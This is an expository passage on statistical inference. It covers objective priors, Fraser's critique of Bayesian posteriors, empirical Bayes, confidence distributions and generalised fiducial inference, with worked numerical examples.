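For a normal sample with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, Jeffreys' general rule takes the square root of the determinant of the information matrix, which gives the prior 1/σ². Jeffreys recommended 1/σ instead, and a sample of two observations shows why. If the observations are 1 and 5, the prior 1/σ gives a 50% posterior interval for μ from 1 to 5, the same as Student's t. The prior 1/σ² gives 1.85 to 4.15, and 50% intervals calculated with this prior contain μ in only a third of repeated samples of two.

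The model generates data by stretching standard noise by σ and then shifting it by μ. The prior 1/σ², called the left Haar prior, stays the same if one shifts and stretches the finished data, while 1/σ, the right Haar prior, stays the same if one shifts and stretches the noise before μ and σ act. The right Haar prior gives exact coverage for both μ and σ at every sample size, and the same holds for any other error distribution of known shape. The right Haar prior also underlies Fraser's structural models. *On predictive probability matching priors* (2008) reports that right Haar priors also give exact coverage for predictions of future observations, provided the prediction regions respect the model's group of transformations.

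Exact coverage does not settle the betting question. Since the prior 1/σ reproduces Student's t, Brown's relevant subset applies to this posterior as well.

### No prior for every question

Peers extended the theory to nuisance parameters in 1965. The condition is simplest when the interest and nuisance parameters are orthogonal, meaning roughly that errors in estimating one are unrelated to errors in estimating the others. The coverage error then falls to order 1/n if the prior is the square root of the information about the interest parameter, multiplied by any function of the nuisance parameters. In the normal model, any function of σ alone works for μ, and 1/σ times any function of μ works for σ, so only 1/σ works for both.

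Such agreement is often unavailable. For two normal measurements, with means μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, there are two right Haar priors:

1/(σ₁²(1 − ρ²)) and 1/(σ₂²(1 − ρ²)).

The two priors correspond to the two orders in which Mauldon could take the measurements in his fiducial example. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, report that the first works well for μ₁, σ₁ and ρ but gives problematic posteriors for μ₂ and σ₂, and the second does the reverse. Averaging the two formulas gives a prior that is worse than either. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives 1/(σ₁σ₂(1 − ρ²)), which they recommend as an all-purpose compromise. Jeffreys' general rule gives another prior, which is the one that failed for the students' eigenvalue ratio.

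### Reference priors

José Bernardo proposed the main response to this problem, the reference prior, in 1979 and developed it with James Berger. The reference prior maximizes the average difference between the prior and the posterior in the limit of unlimited data. The average is taken over the possible data, and the difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With one parameter and a smooth model, the reference prior is Jeffreys' prior.

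When there are nuisance parameters, the method first applies Jeffreys' rule to them while holding the parameter of interest fixed. It then chooses the prior for the parameter of interest that leaves the most to learn about that parameter alone. Treating the two kinds of parameter differently matters most when there are many nuisance parameters.

Suppose a laboratory measures each of 100 blood samples twice with the same instrument and wants to know the variance σ² of the measurement error. The 100 true values are nuisance parameters. The differences within the pairs give an estimate of σ², which we can take to be 1. Jeffreys' general rule contributes a factor of 1/σ for each of the 100 true values, on top of the factor for σ² itself, so the prior heavily favours small errors. The posterior for σ² has a mean of 0.505 and a standard deviation of 0.05. As the number of blood samples grows, the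 posterior concentrates around half the true variance.

With σ² fixed, the reference prior is flat in the 100 true values, and the second step gives the prior 1/σ² for the variance. The posterior for σ² has mean 1.02 and standard deviation 0.15, and its intervals have exactly their stated coverage. Ghosh uses this problem, which Neyman and Elizabeth Scott made famous, to show that an objective prior can overcome a difficulty that also makes maximum likelihood fail.

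The drawback is that the prior depends on the question. Berger and colleagues consider 1,000 categories with unknown probabilities and only three observations, two in one category and one in another. Jeffreys' general rule amounts to adding half an observation to each category. The two categories that contain all the data then get a combined probability of 4/503, or 0.8%. Berger and colleagues know of no problem with several parameters in which they would recommend this rule.

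Suppose a table has 1,000 categories and only two are occupied. A reference prior for one category at a time gives estimates of 0.625 and 0.375 for the occupied categories and 0.125 for each empty one. The first two are plausible answers to separate questions, but all 1,000 estimates add up to almost 126 instead of 1, so they cannot be one person's beliefs about the same table. Berger and colleagues therefore also look for a single prior whose answers are close, on average, to the separate reference answers. In this example, that prior adds a thousandth of an observation to each category, which gives sensible estimates of about 0.50 and 0.25 for the occupied ones. The estimates for the whole table are then coherent, but some accuracy on the individual questions is lost.

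Reference priors are also designed around information rather than coverage, and the two criteria can lead to different priors. *J. K. Ghosh's contribution to statistics* (2008) describes a two-parameter result in which the matching prior is the reference prior obtained by swapping the roles of the interest and nuisance parameters.

### A prior that depends on the experiment

A subjective Bayesian, for whom a prior expresses someone's actual beliefs, has a more basic objection: Jeffreys' prior depends on the Fisher information, and so on the design of the experiment. Suppose a treatment succeeds in 3 patients out of 12. If the researchers planned to treat exactly 12, Jeffreys' prior for the success rate p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), and the posterior mean is 0.269. If they planned to stop at the third success, the prior is 1/(p√(1 − p)), and the posterior mean is 0.240. The two likelihoods differ only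 by a constant factor. It is hard to see why an opinion about the treatment, held before the trial, should depend on when the researchers planned to stop.

The statistician Seymour Geisser rejected Jeffreys' prior for this reason and preferred a flat prior on p. But a frequentist cannot ignore the plan, because it affects coverage, just as repeated testing affected the false alarms in Efron's drug trial. A prior meant to control coverage closely must therefore account for the plan, while a prior representing belief about p should not. The conflict is sharpest when someone runs both kinds of trial on the same treatment and needs a different prior for each, even though the success rate is the same.

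Bernardo, in *Reference Analysis*, replies that reference priors are proposed as formal standards for scientific communication, not as descriptions of personal beliefs. This is a reasonable answer, but it gives up the usual argument for coherence, which concerns how to revise beliefs that someone actually holds. The resulting posterior needs another justification, and good coverage is the obvious candidate. Efron similarly judges an estimate's accuracy by calculating how much it would vary in repeated samples. McKinney, in *On Efron's "Frequentist Accuracy of Bayesian Estimates"*, quotes him as willing to use an estimate from an uninformative prior, but not to trust "a self-selected choice of prior" to determine how accurate it is.

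### Fraser's attack and the replies

Fraser (2011) goes much further in *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?*. Bayes' theorem combines two probability distributions, the prior and the model. If a known random process produced θ, the prior describes that process and the result is ordinary probability. If the statistician has made up the prior, Fraser argues, the theorem "does not produce probabilities from no probabilities", and the posterior is only a convenient approximation to confidence. Outside location models, the fiducial argument disagrees with Bayes' theorem, which Lindley blamed on the fiducial argument and Fraser blames on the posterior.

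His examples show how large the disagreement can be. In the first, the instrument from earlier sections measures a mass, which cannot be negative, and the prior is flat over the possible masses. The posterior median should be below the true mass in half of repetitions. If the true mass is 1, the median is below it in only 38% of repetitions. If the true mass is 0, the median is never below it, because the posterior puts all its probability above 0.

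The second example is about estimating how far a point on a plane is from the origin when each of its two coordinates is measured with a standard error of 1. A flat prior gives exact coverage for each coordinate but not for the distance. If the measured distance is 5, the posterior probability that the true distance is greater than 5 is 54%. But measured distances tend to be too long, because a sideways error in either direction adds to them. If the true distance were 5, the measured distance would exceed it in 54% of repetitions, so the confidence that the true distance is greater than 5 is only 46%. The error is of order 1/√n and can become very large with many coordinates, as Stein's example in a later section shows.

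In the third example, the variance of a normal measurement depends slightly on its mean. Fraser shows that no prior chosen before seeing the data reproduces the confidence limits at every level. The remaining error is of order 1/n, which matches the accuracy Welch and Peers promised, so the error matters more to Fraser's argument about principle than to most practical work.

*Statistical Science* printed four replies. Three are titled *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"* and are by Christian Robert (2011), Tong Zhang (2011), and Kesar Singh and Min-ge Xie (2011). Robert denies that Bayesian intervals ever aimed at coverage. In his view, they describe the parameter given the observed data, and their agreement with confidence intervals in location models is a coincidence. He is content with the result for the bounded mass because the posterior takes the bound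 into account. This is easy to sympathise with, since a confidence interval can consist entirely of negative masses. But Robert treats the prior as a reference measure needed to make any probability statement, and his defence leaves open where that prior comes from.

Zhang objects that correct coverage can come with needlessly vague conclusions. Suppose θ is either 0 or 1, and the measurement has a standard error of 10 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. A reading of 1 is about 100 times as probable if θ is 1, but Fraser's method keeps both values in its 90% region because the reading is unremarkable under either. Another 90% rule excludes 0 for readings close to 1 and makes up the lost coverage by including 0 for other readings that would seldom occur if θ were 1. Fraser's method misses this improvement because it tests each value of θ separately, whereas a likelihood compares each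 value with the alternatives. Singh and Xie think it debatable whether Bayesians should worry about coverage, and defend confidence distributions as purely frequentist tools. The next section examines these distributions.

In the fourth reply, *Frasian Inference*, Wasserman (2011) agrees with Fraser and adds worse cases. When the unknown is an entire distribution function, the usual Bayesian method can produce 95% bands whose coverage is zero for some distributions, while a simple frequentist band works for all of them. But Wasserman also shows how to use a prior without relying on it for coverage. Suppose we have 19 observations and want to predict the next one. We add each candidate value to the data in turn, calculate the Bayesian predictive density at all 20 values, and discard the candidate if its density is the lowest. The actual next observation is equally likely to have any rank among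 the 20, so the remaining values include it at least 95% of the time, even if the prior and the model are wrong. A good prior makes the region smaller. This method combines the two schools, although its guarantee covers future observations and not θ.

Fraser (2011), in *Rejoinder*, imagines an oracle who knows the true θ in a long series of applications. The oracle finds that 95% confidence limits are right 95% of the time, whatever the values of θ, while posterior limits are generally right at their stated rate only if those values follow the assumed prior. This is a good argument against trusting an invented prior. But the oracle counts all the applications together, and an opponent who looks at the data, like Paula in the previous section, can pick out groups in which confidence limits are wrong more than 5% of the time. Fraser also criticizes his own side, calling any inference distribution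 for several parameters "inherently a contradiction", whether it comes from a prior or a pivot.

### Estimating the prior from parallel problems

Efron's preferred compromise is empirical Bayes, which needs data from many similar problems. In *A 250-Year Argument*, Efron describes a study that measured the activity of 6,033 genes in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 healthy men. For each gene, the standardised difference x between the two groups is approximately normal around the gene's true effect δ, with standard deviation 1. The largest x is 5.29, for gene 610.

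That figure is probably too high. Gene 610 came first among 6,033, most likely because it has a large effect and because the random error also happened to be positive. To correct for this luck, one would like to know the prior π(δ), which here means the actual spread of true effects among the genes. Nobody observes it, but a result called Tweedie's formula makes it unnecessary to know π itself. Let m(x) be the density of the observed differences across all genes, the result of adding normal error to effects drawn from π. Then

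E(δ | x) = x + m′(x)/m(x),

where m′ is the slope of m. The formula holds because the slope of a normal density at x, for a gene with effect δ, is (δ − x) times its height. Averaging over the genes gives m′(x), and dividing by m(x) gives the average of δ − x among genes with reading x.

Everything on the right can be estimated from the histogram of the 6,033 differences. Efron fitted a smooth curve to it and used the curve in place of m. The curve falls steeply at 5.29, so the correction there is −1.22 and the estimated effect is 4.07. Most differences between −2 and 2 shrink almost to zero, and about 93% of the genes have estimated effects near zero, as expected if most genes are unrelated to prostate cancer.

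Empirical Bayes gives a Bayesian answer using a prior based on a frequency, like the doctor's figure for twins. It is accurate on average over the genes, but this does not guarantee coverage for each possible effect of gene 610. It also assumes that the other genes are a suitable comparison. If biologists already suspected gene 610, a smaller group of suspected genes might be more relevant, but it would give a rougher estimate of the curve. Even with all 6,033 genes, few readings lie near 5.29, so the curve is least certain where the correction matters most. Strict Bayesians also object that the prior comes from the same data it helps to interpret. In a note on McKinney's post, the philosopher Deborah Mayo recalls Lindley's remark that "there's nothing less Bayesian than empirical Bayes".

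If the researchers had measured only gene 610, they would have a single reading of 5.29 instead of a histogram, and they could not estimate the slope of m from it. The reading could come from a population in which effects of 5 are common, where it would need little correction, or from one in which they are very rare. For an isolated problem like this, any prior has to come from a rule or an opinion.

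## Confidence distributions: reporting every confidence interval at once

A confidence distribution records the confidence intervals for one parameter at every level, and it only has to give those intervals their stated coverage. It often contains the same numbers as Fisher's fiducial distribution, which ran into trouble because Fisher treated it as an ordinary probability distribution for the parameter. David Cox used the name "confidence distribution" in 1958, and the idea revived around 2000, mainly through Efron and groups of statisticians in Oslo and at Rutgers University.

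### One function for every level

Let ψ be the parameter of interest and y the data. A function C(ψ, y) is a confidence distribution if it meets two conditions:

- For each data set y, C(ψ, y) is a distribution function in ψ, so it rises from 0 to 1 as ψ increases.
- At the true value ψ₀, C(ψ₀, Y) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over repeated samples Y.

The second condition guarantees the coverage. If the upper limit for ψ is the point where C reaches 0.95, the true value ψ₀ lies below the limit exactly when C(ψ₀, Y) is below 0.95. Because C(ψ₀, Y) is uniform, this happens in 95% of repetitions. The same reasoning works at every other level.

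For the instrument with standard deviation 1, C(θ, x) = Φ(θ − x), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. After a reading of x = 5, C equals 0.05 at θ = 3.355 and 0.95 at θ = 6.645, the ends of the usual 90% interval.

C also gives p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed if a hypothesis is true. In the example, C(3) = 0.023 is the p-value for the hypothesis that θ is at most 3, because a reading of 5 or more has probability 0.023 when θ is 3. The two-sided p-value for the hypothesis that θ is exactly 3 is twice the smaller of C(3) and 1 − C(3), or 0.046. But the confidence in a region is not always a p-value. C assigns only 8% confidence to the values between 4.9 and 5.1, although a reading of 5 is no evidence against them.

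Many statisticians prefer to plot the confidence curve,

cc(ψ) = |1 − 2C(ψ)|.

The confidence curve is zero at the median of the confidence distribution C and rises on both sides. A horizontal line at height 0.9 crosses it at the two ends of the 90% interval. In *Confidence Distribution and Distribution Estimation for Modern Statistical Inference*, Cui and Xie (2021) draw the curve upside down, so its height at each parameter value is the two-sided p-value for testing that value.

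### Building one from a pivot, a likelihood or a count

Any pivot that increases with ψ gives a confidence distribution, because putting a continuous variable into its own distribution function produces a uniform variable. From Student's t one gets

C(μ) = F((μ − x̄)√n / s),

where F is the distribution function of t with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For Darwin's 15 pairs of plants, C(0) is 0.025, the median is 20.93 eighths of an inch, the 50% interval is 14.2 to 27.7, and the 90% interval is 3.8 to 38.1. Fisher's fiducial distribution for the same plants has the same percentages.

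Most models have no exact pivot, but a theorem by Samuel Wilks supplies an approximate one. For each value of ψ, maximise the log-likelihood over the nuisance parameters to get a function ℓ(ψ), whose highest point is at the estimate ψ̂. The deviance is

D(ψ) = 2[ℓ(ψ̂) − ℓ(ψ)].

In large samples from a smooth model, the deviance at the true value has approximately the distribution of Z², the square of a standard normal variable. The probability that Z² is at most D(ψ) is therefore an approximate confidence curve.

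Suppose ten exponential waiting times average one minute. The deviance for the mean θ is 20(log θ + 1/θ − 1). It reaches 2.71, the 90% point of Z², at 0.62 and 1.77. The model also has an exact pivot, which allows a comparison:

| Method | 90% interval for the mean | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact pivot | 0.64 to 1.84 | 90.0% |
| Wilks' theorem | 0.62 to 1.77 | 89.7% |
| Estimate ± 1.645 standard errors | 0.48 to 1.52 | 86.8% |

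The deviance gives a better interval than the symmetric one because it follows the lopsided shape of the likelihood. Hjort and Schweder use it to ask how surprising Usain Bolt's first world record was. They estimate the probability that somebody would run 9.72 seconds or better in 2008, based on 195 fast 100-metre races from 2000 to 2007. The estimate is 0.034, and the 90% interval runs from 0 to 0.189. A symmetric interval of that width around the estimate would include negative probabilities.

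Counts cause the difficulty that led Fisher to exclude them. Efron considers 3 successes in 10 trials, with S the number of successes and θ the success rate. The probability of more than 3 successes and the probability of at least 3 successes both rise from 0 to 1 as θ increases, and neither has a better claim to be C(θ). Efron takes the average:

C(θ) = P(S > 3) + ½P(S = 3).

This half-correction gives an approximate 90% interval from 0.107 to 0.571. If the true rate is 0.21, intervals calculated this way from ten trials contain it only 86.5% of the time. For small samples, *Bridging Bayesian, frequentist and fiducial inferences using confidence distributions* (2020) therefore recommends taking one limit from each of the two functions. Here that gives a wider interval, from 0.087 to 0.607, with coverage of at least 90% whatever the true rate is.

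Efron called the derivative of C the "confidence density", and remarked that both Fisher and Neyman would have hated the name. In 1993 he had shown how to get good approximate confidence densities from approximate intervals, even with many nuisance parameters. The bootstrap is one way to get them. For the 22 students' eigenvalue ratio, using the bootstrap estimates directly as a confidence distribution would give 42% confidence that the true ratio is below the original estimate of 0.793. Because that estimate tends to be too high, Efron's bias correction raises this to 58%.

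### The least spread around the truth

The definition allows several confidence distributions for the same parameter. When the instrument shows 5 and then 3, we can build one from the first reading alone or from the mean of the two, and both meet the two conditions exactly. Fisher could accept only the one based on the mean. A frequentist treats them as two estimates of different quality and still has to find the best one.

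Schweder and Hjort (2002), in *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors*, adapt the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about tests, to compare confidence distributions. They measure how far a confidence distribution spreads from the true value of the parameter ψ by averaging a penalty over it. The penalty is zero at the true value and never decreases as one moves away on either side. Suppose the model has a single sufficient statistic S, and larger values of S always favour larger values of ψ over smaller ones. Then the confidence distribution based on S has the least spread for every such penalty and every true value, in the sense that its spread exceeds any given amount no more often than any rival's.

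This follows from the link to testing. For a value ψ₁ below the truth, C(ψ₁) is the p-value for the false hypothesis that ψ is at most ψ₁. By the lemma, the test based on S is the most powerful, so it tends to give this hypothesis the smallest p-value, which means C puts as little confidence as possible below ψ₁. The same argument applies above the truth.

The theorem extends to nuisance parameters in exponential families, a class that includes many standard models. The logarithm of the density must have the form

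ψS + χ₁A₁ + … + χₚAₚ − k(ψ, χ),

plus a term that depends only on the data, where the χs are nuisance parameters and S and the As are statistics. The best confidence distribution is then the probability, for each ψ, that S exceeds its observed value given the observed values of the As. Conditioning on the As removes the nuisance parameters completely.

Hjort and Schweder apply this to six trials of the drug lidocaine in heart attack patients. They assume that the drug multiplies the death rate by the same factor γ in every trial, and that each trial has its own underlying death rate. These six rates are the nuisance parameters. If a trial had equal groups, a death would come from the treated group with probability γ/(1 + γ), whatever the underlying rate. So once the total number of deaths in each trial is fixed, the number B in all the treated groups together depends only on γ. The optimal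 confidence distribution, with the half-correction, is

C(γ) = P(B > b) + ½P(B = b),

where b is the observed number and both probabilities are conditional on the six totals. Hjort and Schweder calculate it by simulation. The estimate of γ is 1.73, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 3.03. C(1) is 0.021, so the trials give 2.1% confidence that the drug does not raise the death rate.

An ordinary test at the 5% level would show only that the increase is significant. The curve also shows that the data are compatible with anything from almost no increase to a tripled death rate. The optimality holds only under the model and among methods with correct coverage. It is not guaranteed if the drug's effect differs between trials, and a Bayesian with good prior information could give a narrower answer.

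### Combining separate studies

In the lidocaine example, one likelihood covers all six trials. Often a statistician has only the published intervals. A method from Singh, Xie and Strawderman (2005), in *Combining information from independent sources through confidence distributions*, needs nothing more than a confidence distribution from each study. One version of it is

C(ψ) = Φ(w₁Φ⁻¹(C₁(ψ)) + … + wₖΦ⁻¹(Cₖ(ψ))),

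with fixed weights whose squares add up to 1. At the true value, each Cⱼ is uniform, so each Φ⁻¹(Cⱼ) is standard normal. If the studies are independent, the weighted sum is also standard normal, and Φ turns it back into a uniform variable. For the readings 5 and 3 with equal weights, the formula gives the normal distribution centred on 4 with standard deviation 0.707, the same as using the mean. Replacing Φ with other functions yields the classical ways of combining p-values, including Fisher's.

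Cunen and Hjort (2020), in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, take a different route, which they call II-CC-FF. Independent Inspection produces a confidence distribution from each source. Confidence Conversion turns each one into an approximate log-likelihood,

−½[Φ⁻¹(Cⱼ(ψⱼ))]².

Focused Fusion adds these together, maximises over everything except the parameter of interest, and applies Wilks' theorem. The sources need not all measure the same thing. In the main illustration, eleven trials tested whether certain drugs reduce bleeding after childbirth. Six reported average blood loss in millilitres. The other five reported only how many women lost more than 500 ml, which gives information about the drug's effect only relative to the variation between women. The six trials supply an estimate of that variation, so the other five can contribute. Combining all eleven gives an estimated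 reduction of 83.7 ml, with a 95% interval from 73.1 to 94.4.

For the lidocaine trials, II-CC-FF almost exactly reproduces the optimal curve using only the six separate curves. But the conversion step can go wrong, because different models can lead to the same confidence distribution. Schweder and Hjort give an example in which C rises evenly between ψ = 0.4 and ψ = 0.8. It could come from a model whose likelihood is flat over this range, or from one whose likelihood increases steadily up to 0.8. Suppose a second study measures ψ as 0.6 with a standard error of 0.1. The combined likelihood then peaks at 0.60 under the first model and at 0.64 under the second. Because C alone doesn't show which model is right, they ask researchers to publish the pivot and its distribution as well. The method of Singh and colleagues keeps its coverage without these, but it may lose some of the information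 in the data.

The same problem arises when the input is expert opinion. Schweder and Hjort reanalysed the bowhead whale stock off Alaska, using a model that had only two free parameters but prior distributions for three quantities. A Bayesian analysis had averaged the conflicting priors. Schweder and Hjort instead treated all three as confidence distributions, converted them to likelihoods, and added the survey data. Their 95% interval for the stock's maximum sustainable yield rate was 1.6% to 4.3%, compared with 1.1% to 3.3% in the Bayesian analysis. They had to assume, "for simplicity", that each prior came from a normal pivot. If a prior is only an expert's opinion, it isn't based on repeated samples, and the coverage of the final interval depends on an assumption that nobody can check.

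### Cox's "snag"

So far ψ has been a single quantity. Replacing it with an increasing function of itself, such as its logarithm, is safe because the ends of every interval move to the new scale, but other functions are less safe.

Suppose the instrument measures a displacement θ to the left or right, and we want to know its size, |θ|. If we derive a distribution for |θ| from the confidence distribution for θ, which is normal around the reading, the 95% lower limit for |θ| is never below 0.063, even for a reading of exactly 0. If the true displacement is 0.05, every lower limit is too high, so the coverage is zero.

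The original confidence distribution was exact, so the error comes from the calculation. The uniform condition only concerns limits for θ that move with the data, so it does not ensure reliable confidence in a fixed region, such as the values between −0.05 and 0.05. Martin finds a similar problem in examples with one and two normal means. After a non-linear transformation, the distribution generally gives the transformed confidence region more probability than the region's original confidence level.

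A valid answer for |θ| requires a new calculation based on the size of the reading. Let C(ψ) be the probability, if |θ| = ψ, of a reading at least as far from zero as the one observed. If the reading is 0.5, C(0) is 0.62, so 62% of the confidence is at exactly zero. This 0.62 is the p-value for no displacement, and it would be odd to read it as a 62% belief that the displacement is exactly zero.

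Point masses of this kind occur in real problems. Hjort and Schweder discuss an economic model from Christopher Sims's Nobel lecture in which one coefficient cannot be negative, although its unrestricted estimate is negative. Their confidence distribution has a mass of 0.90 at zero, while all of Sims's posterior probability is above zero. The physicists' practice of raising impossible limits to zero also creates a point mass there. It preserves the coverage, but the result looks even less like a set of beliefs.

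This problem becomes general when there are several parameters. In Fraser's example of a point measured on a plane, the intervals for each coordinate have exact coverage, but the joint distribution gives the wrong confidence for the distance from the origin. In a comment printed with Efron's 1998 article, Cox agreed with Fisher that one can attach probability statements to an unknown parameter without a prior. But he added that we cannot manipulate or combine such distributions using the ordinary laws of probability.

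Statisticians disagree about whether to use joint confidence distributions for several parameters. *Confidence distributions for the parameters in an autoregressive process* (2025) extends the definition to several parameters and derives joint confidence regions. In a 2013 remark quoted in *Possibilistic inferential models*, Schweder and Hjort advised that joint confidence distributions "should not be sought", because they can easily mislead a statistician. Efron responded to a similar worry by constructing a separate confidence density for each quantity of interest. That restores the coverage, but the separate answers need not be consistent with each other, as also happens when each question has its own reference prior.

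### A ratio with no proper distribution

For some parameters even a single confidence distribution is unavailable. Suppose two independent measurements, each with standard error 1, give 2 and 1, and we want the ratio ψ of the first true value to the second. E. C. Fieller's method, from the 1940s and 1950s, starts from the fact that if the ratio is ψ, then the first true value minus ψ times the second is zero. So

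T(ψ) = (ψ · 1 − 2)/√(1 + ψ²)

is a standard normal variable at the true ratio, apart from the substitution of the observed 2 and 1. Keeping every ψ for which T is not too extreme gives regions with exact coverage:

| Confidence level | Region for the ratio |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.03 to 6.31 |
| 90% | Above 0.29, or below −2.63 |
| 98% | Every possible value |

The second true value could well be zero or slightly negative, so the ratio could be enormous in either direction. As ψ goes from minus infinity to infinity, T first falls from −1 to −2.24 and then rises to 1. A distribution function never decreases, so Φ(T) is not a confidence distribution. A confidence curve still exists, because it only needs a region for each level, and the regions may be in two pieces. This is one reason Cunen and Hjort consider the curve more fundamental.

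Drawing each true value from its own confidence distribution and dividing the draws would give a proper distribution for the ratio, but its limits would always be finite, and finite limits cannot have the right coverage here. If the first true value is 2, the ratio is 2,000 when the second is 0.001 and 20,000 when it is 0.0001, although the measurements have almost the same distribution in both cases. As the second value approaches zero, the ratio eventually falls outside the interval given by any rule that always reports a finite one.

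Schweder and Hjort describe a case from Norwegian monetary policy. Economists wanted to estimate the weight of the interest rate relative to the exchange rate, which is a ratio of two regression coefficients that theory requires to be non-negative. Their 95% confidence interval ran from zero to infinity, which is embarrassing because such an interval is certain to contain the ratio. In this case Fieller's function rises steadily over the possible values, but only from 0.025 to 0.962. Schweder and Hjort accept it as a confidence distribution with a total of 0.937 instead of 1, and conclude that the data support no informative statement with more than 93.7% confidence.

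The missing 6.3% of confidence accurately reflects how weak the data are. A posterior from a proper prior could not have this gap, because its total probability is always 1. But the ratio must have some value, so it is hard to regard a distribution with this gap as anyone's belief about it.

### An estimator or a posterior

Min-ge Xie and Kesar Singh regard a confidence distribution as an estimator that produces a distribution instead of a number. Statisticians call a point estimator unbiased if its average equals the true value, regardless of how they derived it. Similarly, any rule that turns data into a distribution for ψ is a confidence distribution if its intervals have the right coverage, whether the rule comes from a bootstrap, a likelihood, a fiducial argument or Bayes' theorem. This view does not require ψ to be random.

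In 2002 Schweder and Hjort insisted that a confidence distribution "distributes confidence and not probability", but they also called it a frequentist posterior. By 2017 they went further, describing it as an epistemic probability distribution and suggesting that it might be the "gold standard" for such distributions. Efron had already speculated in 1998 that the confidence density is the posterior one would get by integrating out the nuisance parameters in an objective way.

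Xie and Singh's view is easier to defend. If C is only an estimator, Cox's snag is not a paradox, because nobody expects the square of an unbiased estimate to be an unbiased estimate of the square. But C then no longer measures how strongly to believe a statement about ψ, and Christian Robert has objected that it is just a new way to display a family of confidence regions. The stronger view does address belief, but its defenders have to explain why a distribution that fails under ordinary probability calculations, and can be a poor guide to betting, should be called a probability.

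The same difference affects the claim that confidence distributions unite the Bayesian, fiducial and frequentist schools. Uniting them is the aim of the "BFF" programme, named after their initials, whose conferences began in Shanghai in 2014. There is good evidence that the schools agree on the numbers. Hjort and Schweder cite a study of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, in which the posterior and the confidence distribution were indistinguishable.

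*Bridging Bayesian, frequentist and fiducial inferences using confidence distributions* combines results from all three schools. Four simulated studies each estimate the same correlation from 200 pairs of observations. One uses a fiducial method, two use frequentist methods, and one uses a Bayesian posterior from a flat prior. The combined interval is about half as wide as each study's 95% interval. In 1,000 repetitions, it had its stated coverage.

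The same work also argues that a parameter has both a fixed and a random version. If the instrument reads 5, a computer can draw values θ* from a normal distribution centered at 5, and the differences θ* − 5 vary just as the instrument's errors do. These draws are useful for calculating intervals. But the randomness of θ* comes from the computer, so the match does not show that θ itself has this distribution. Step 4 of Fisher's argument still needs a separate justification.

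Combining the four studies works because a flat prior has little effect with 200 pairs, so the posterior is also nearly a confidence distribution. It would fail with an informative prior. Suppose four studies each take one reading of θ with standard error 1, and each team starts from the same normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the readings average 5, applying Bayes' theorem once to all four gives a posterior centred on 4, with standard deviation 0.45. Treating the four separate posteriors as confidence distributions and combining them with equal weights counts the prior four times, and gives a distribution centred on 2.5, with standard deviation 0.35.

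A posterior therefore fits this unification only if it has correct frequentist coverage, and genuine prior information usually prevents that. Coverage is a common standard for judging distributions, and a useful one where no prior information exists, but it is a frequentist standard. Even without prior information, it works best for one parameter at a time. Commenting on Efron's lecture, Rob Kass of Carnegie Mellon University called the situation for one-parameter problems "beautifully peaceful". With several parameters, he thought there was less hope of reconciling the two schools, or of finding a satisfactory unified approach within either one.

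## Generalised fiducial inference

Fisher had no general rule for problems with several parameters, and his critics showed that different pivots could lead to different answers. Since about 2000, Jan Hannig, a statistician at the University of North Carolina, and colleagues have developed a recipe that applies to almost any model a computer can simulate. *On Generalized Fiducial Inference* (Hannig, 2009) sets out the recipe, and *Generalized Fiducial Inference* (Hannig, Iyer and colleagues, 2016) reviews the later theory and applications. Hannig and his colleagues regard the resulting distribution as an estimator of a fixed parameter, as Xie and Singh regard a confidence distribution, and judge it mainly by its coverage.

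### Redrawing the noise

The recipe starts from an equation that describes how the data arise,

x = G(U, θ),

where U is random noise with a known distribution and θ stands for all the unknown parameters. This is a functional model of the kind Dawid and Stone studied. Once x is known, a computer takes the following steps:

1. Draw new noise U* from its known distribution.
2. Find the value θ* that brings G(U*, θ*) as close as possible to the observed x.
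3. Keep θ* if the remaining distance is at most a small tolerance ε, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat many times, and let ε shrink to zero.

The limiting distribution of the values that survive is the generalised fiducial distribution.

Suppose the instrument shows 5 and then 3, each reading being θ plus a standard normal error. If the new errors are 0.9 and −1.2, the best-fitting θ is 4.15, which gives readings of 5.05 and 2.95. The computer keeps this θ unless the tolerance is very small. If the new errors are 0.5 and 0.4, the best-fitting θ is 3.55, which gives 4.05 and 3.95. Adding the same θ to two nearly equal errors cannot produce readings that differ by 2, so the computer discards this draw. As the tolerance shrinks, the distribution of the θ values it keeps approaches a normal distribution centred on 4 with standard deviation 0.707, which is Fisher's answer from the sample mean.

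The tolerance is needed because continuous noise has zero probability of fitting the data exactly. Step 3 specifies the narrow band that Dempster's example lacked, although a different distance measure can give a different band.

Bayesian statisticians use a similar algorithm, called approximate Bayesian computation. They draw θ from the prior, simulate data with that θ, and keep it if the simulated data are close to the real data. The main difference, as Hannig and colleagues point out, is that their algorithm uses the best-fitting value of θ instead of a draw from the prior.

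### The formula

For continuous data, the limit usually has an explicit density. The reason is easiest to see with one observation and one parameter. Let J be the rate at which x would change if θ increased while the noise stayed the same:

J(x, θ) = |∂G(u, θ)/∂θ|,

where u is the noise value that makes G(u, θ) equal to x. A draw U* leads to a parameter between θ and θ + dθ only if G(U*, θ) falls within J · dθ of x, on the appropriate side. The probability of that is f(x | θ) · J · dθ, so the density of θ is the likelihood times J. This is Fisher's 1930 formula in another form.

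With n observations and p parameters, the density is

r(θ | x) = c · f(x | θ) · J(x, θ),

where c makes the total probability 1. There is now one derivative for each observation and each parameter, and together they form a matrix A with n rows and p columns. The factor J, known as a Jacobian, reduces this matrix to a single number in a way that depends on how one measures distance:

- If the distance is the largest error in any single observation, J is a sum over every possible choice of p rows. Each choice contributes the absolute value of its determinant. With one parameter, J is simply the sum of the n absolute derivatives.
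- If the distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, J is the square root of the determinant of AᵀA.

J takes the place of the prior in Bayes' theorem, but it comes from the equation for the data and may depend on the data. The resulting distribution always has total probability 1 and does not depend on the scale used for the parameter.

For a normal sample, the equation is xᵢ = μ + σUᵢ. The derivative with respect to μ is 1, and the derivative with respect to σ is Uᵢ, which equals (xᵢ − μ)/σ. The determinant for observations i and j is therefore

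|Uⱼ − Uᵢ| = |xⱼ − xᵢ|/σ.

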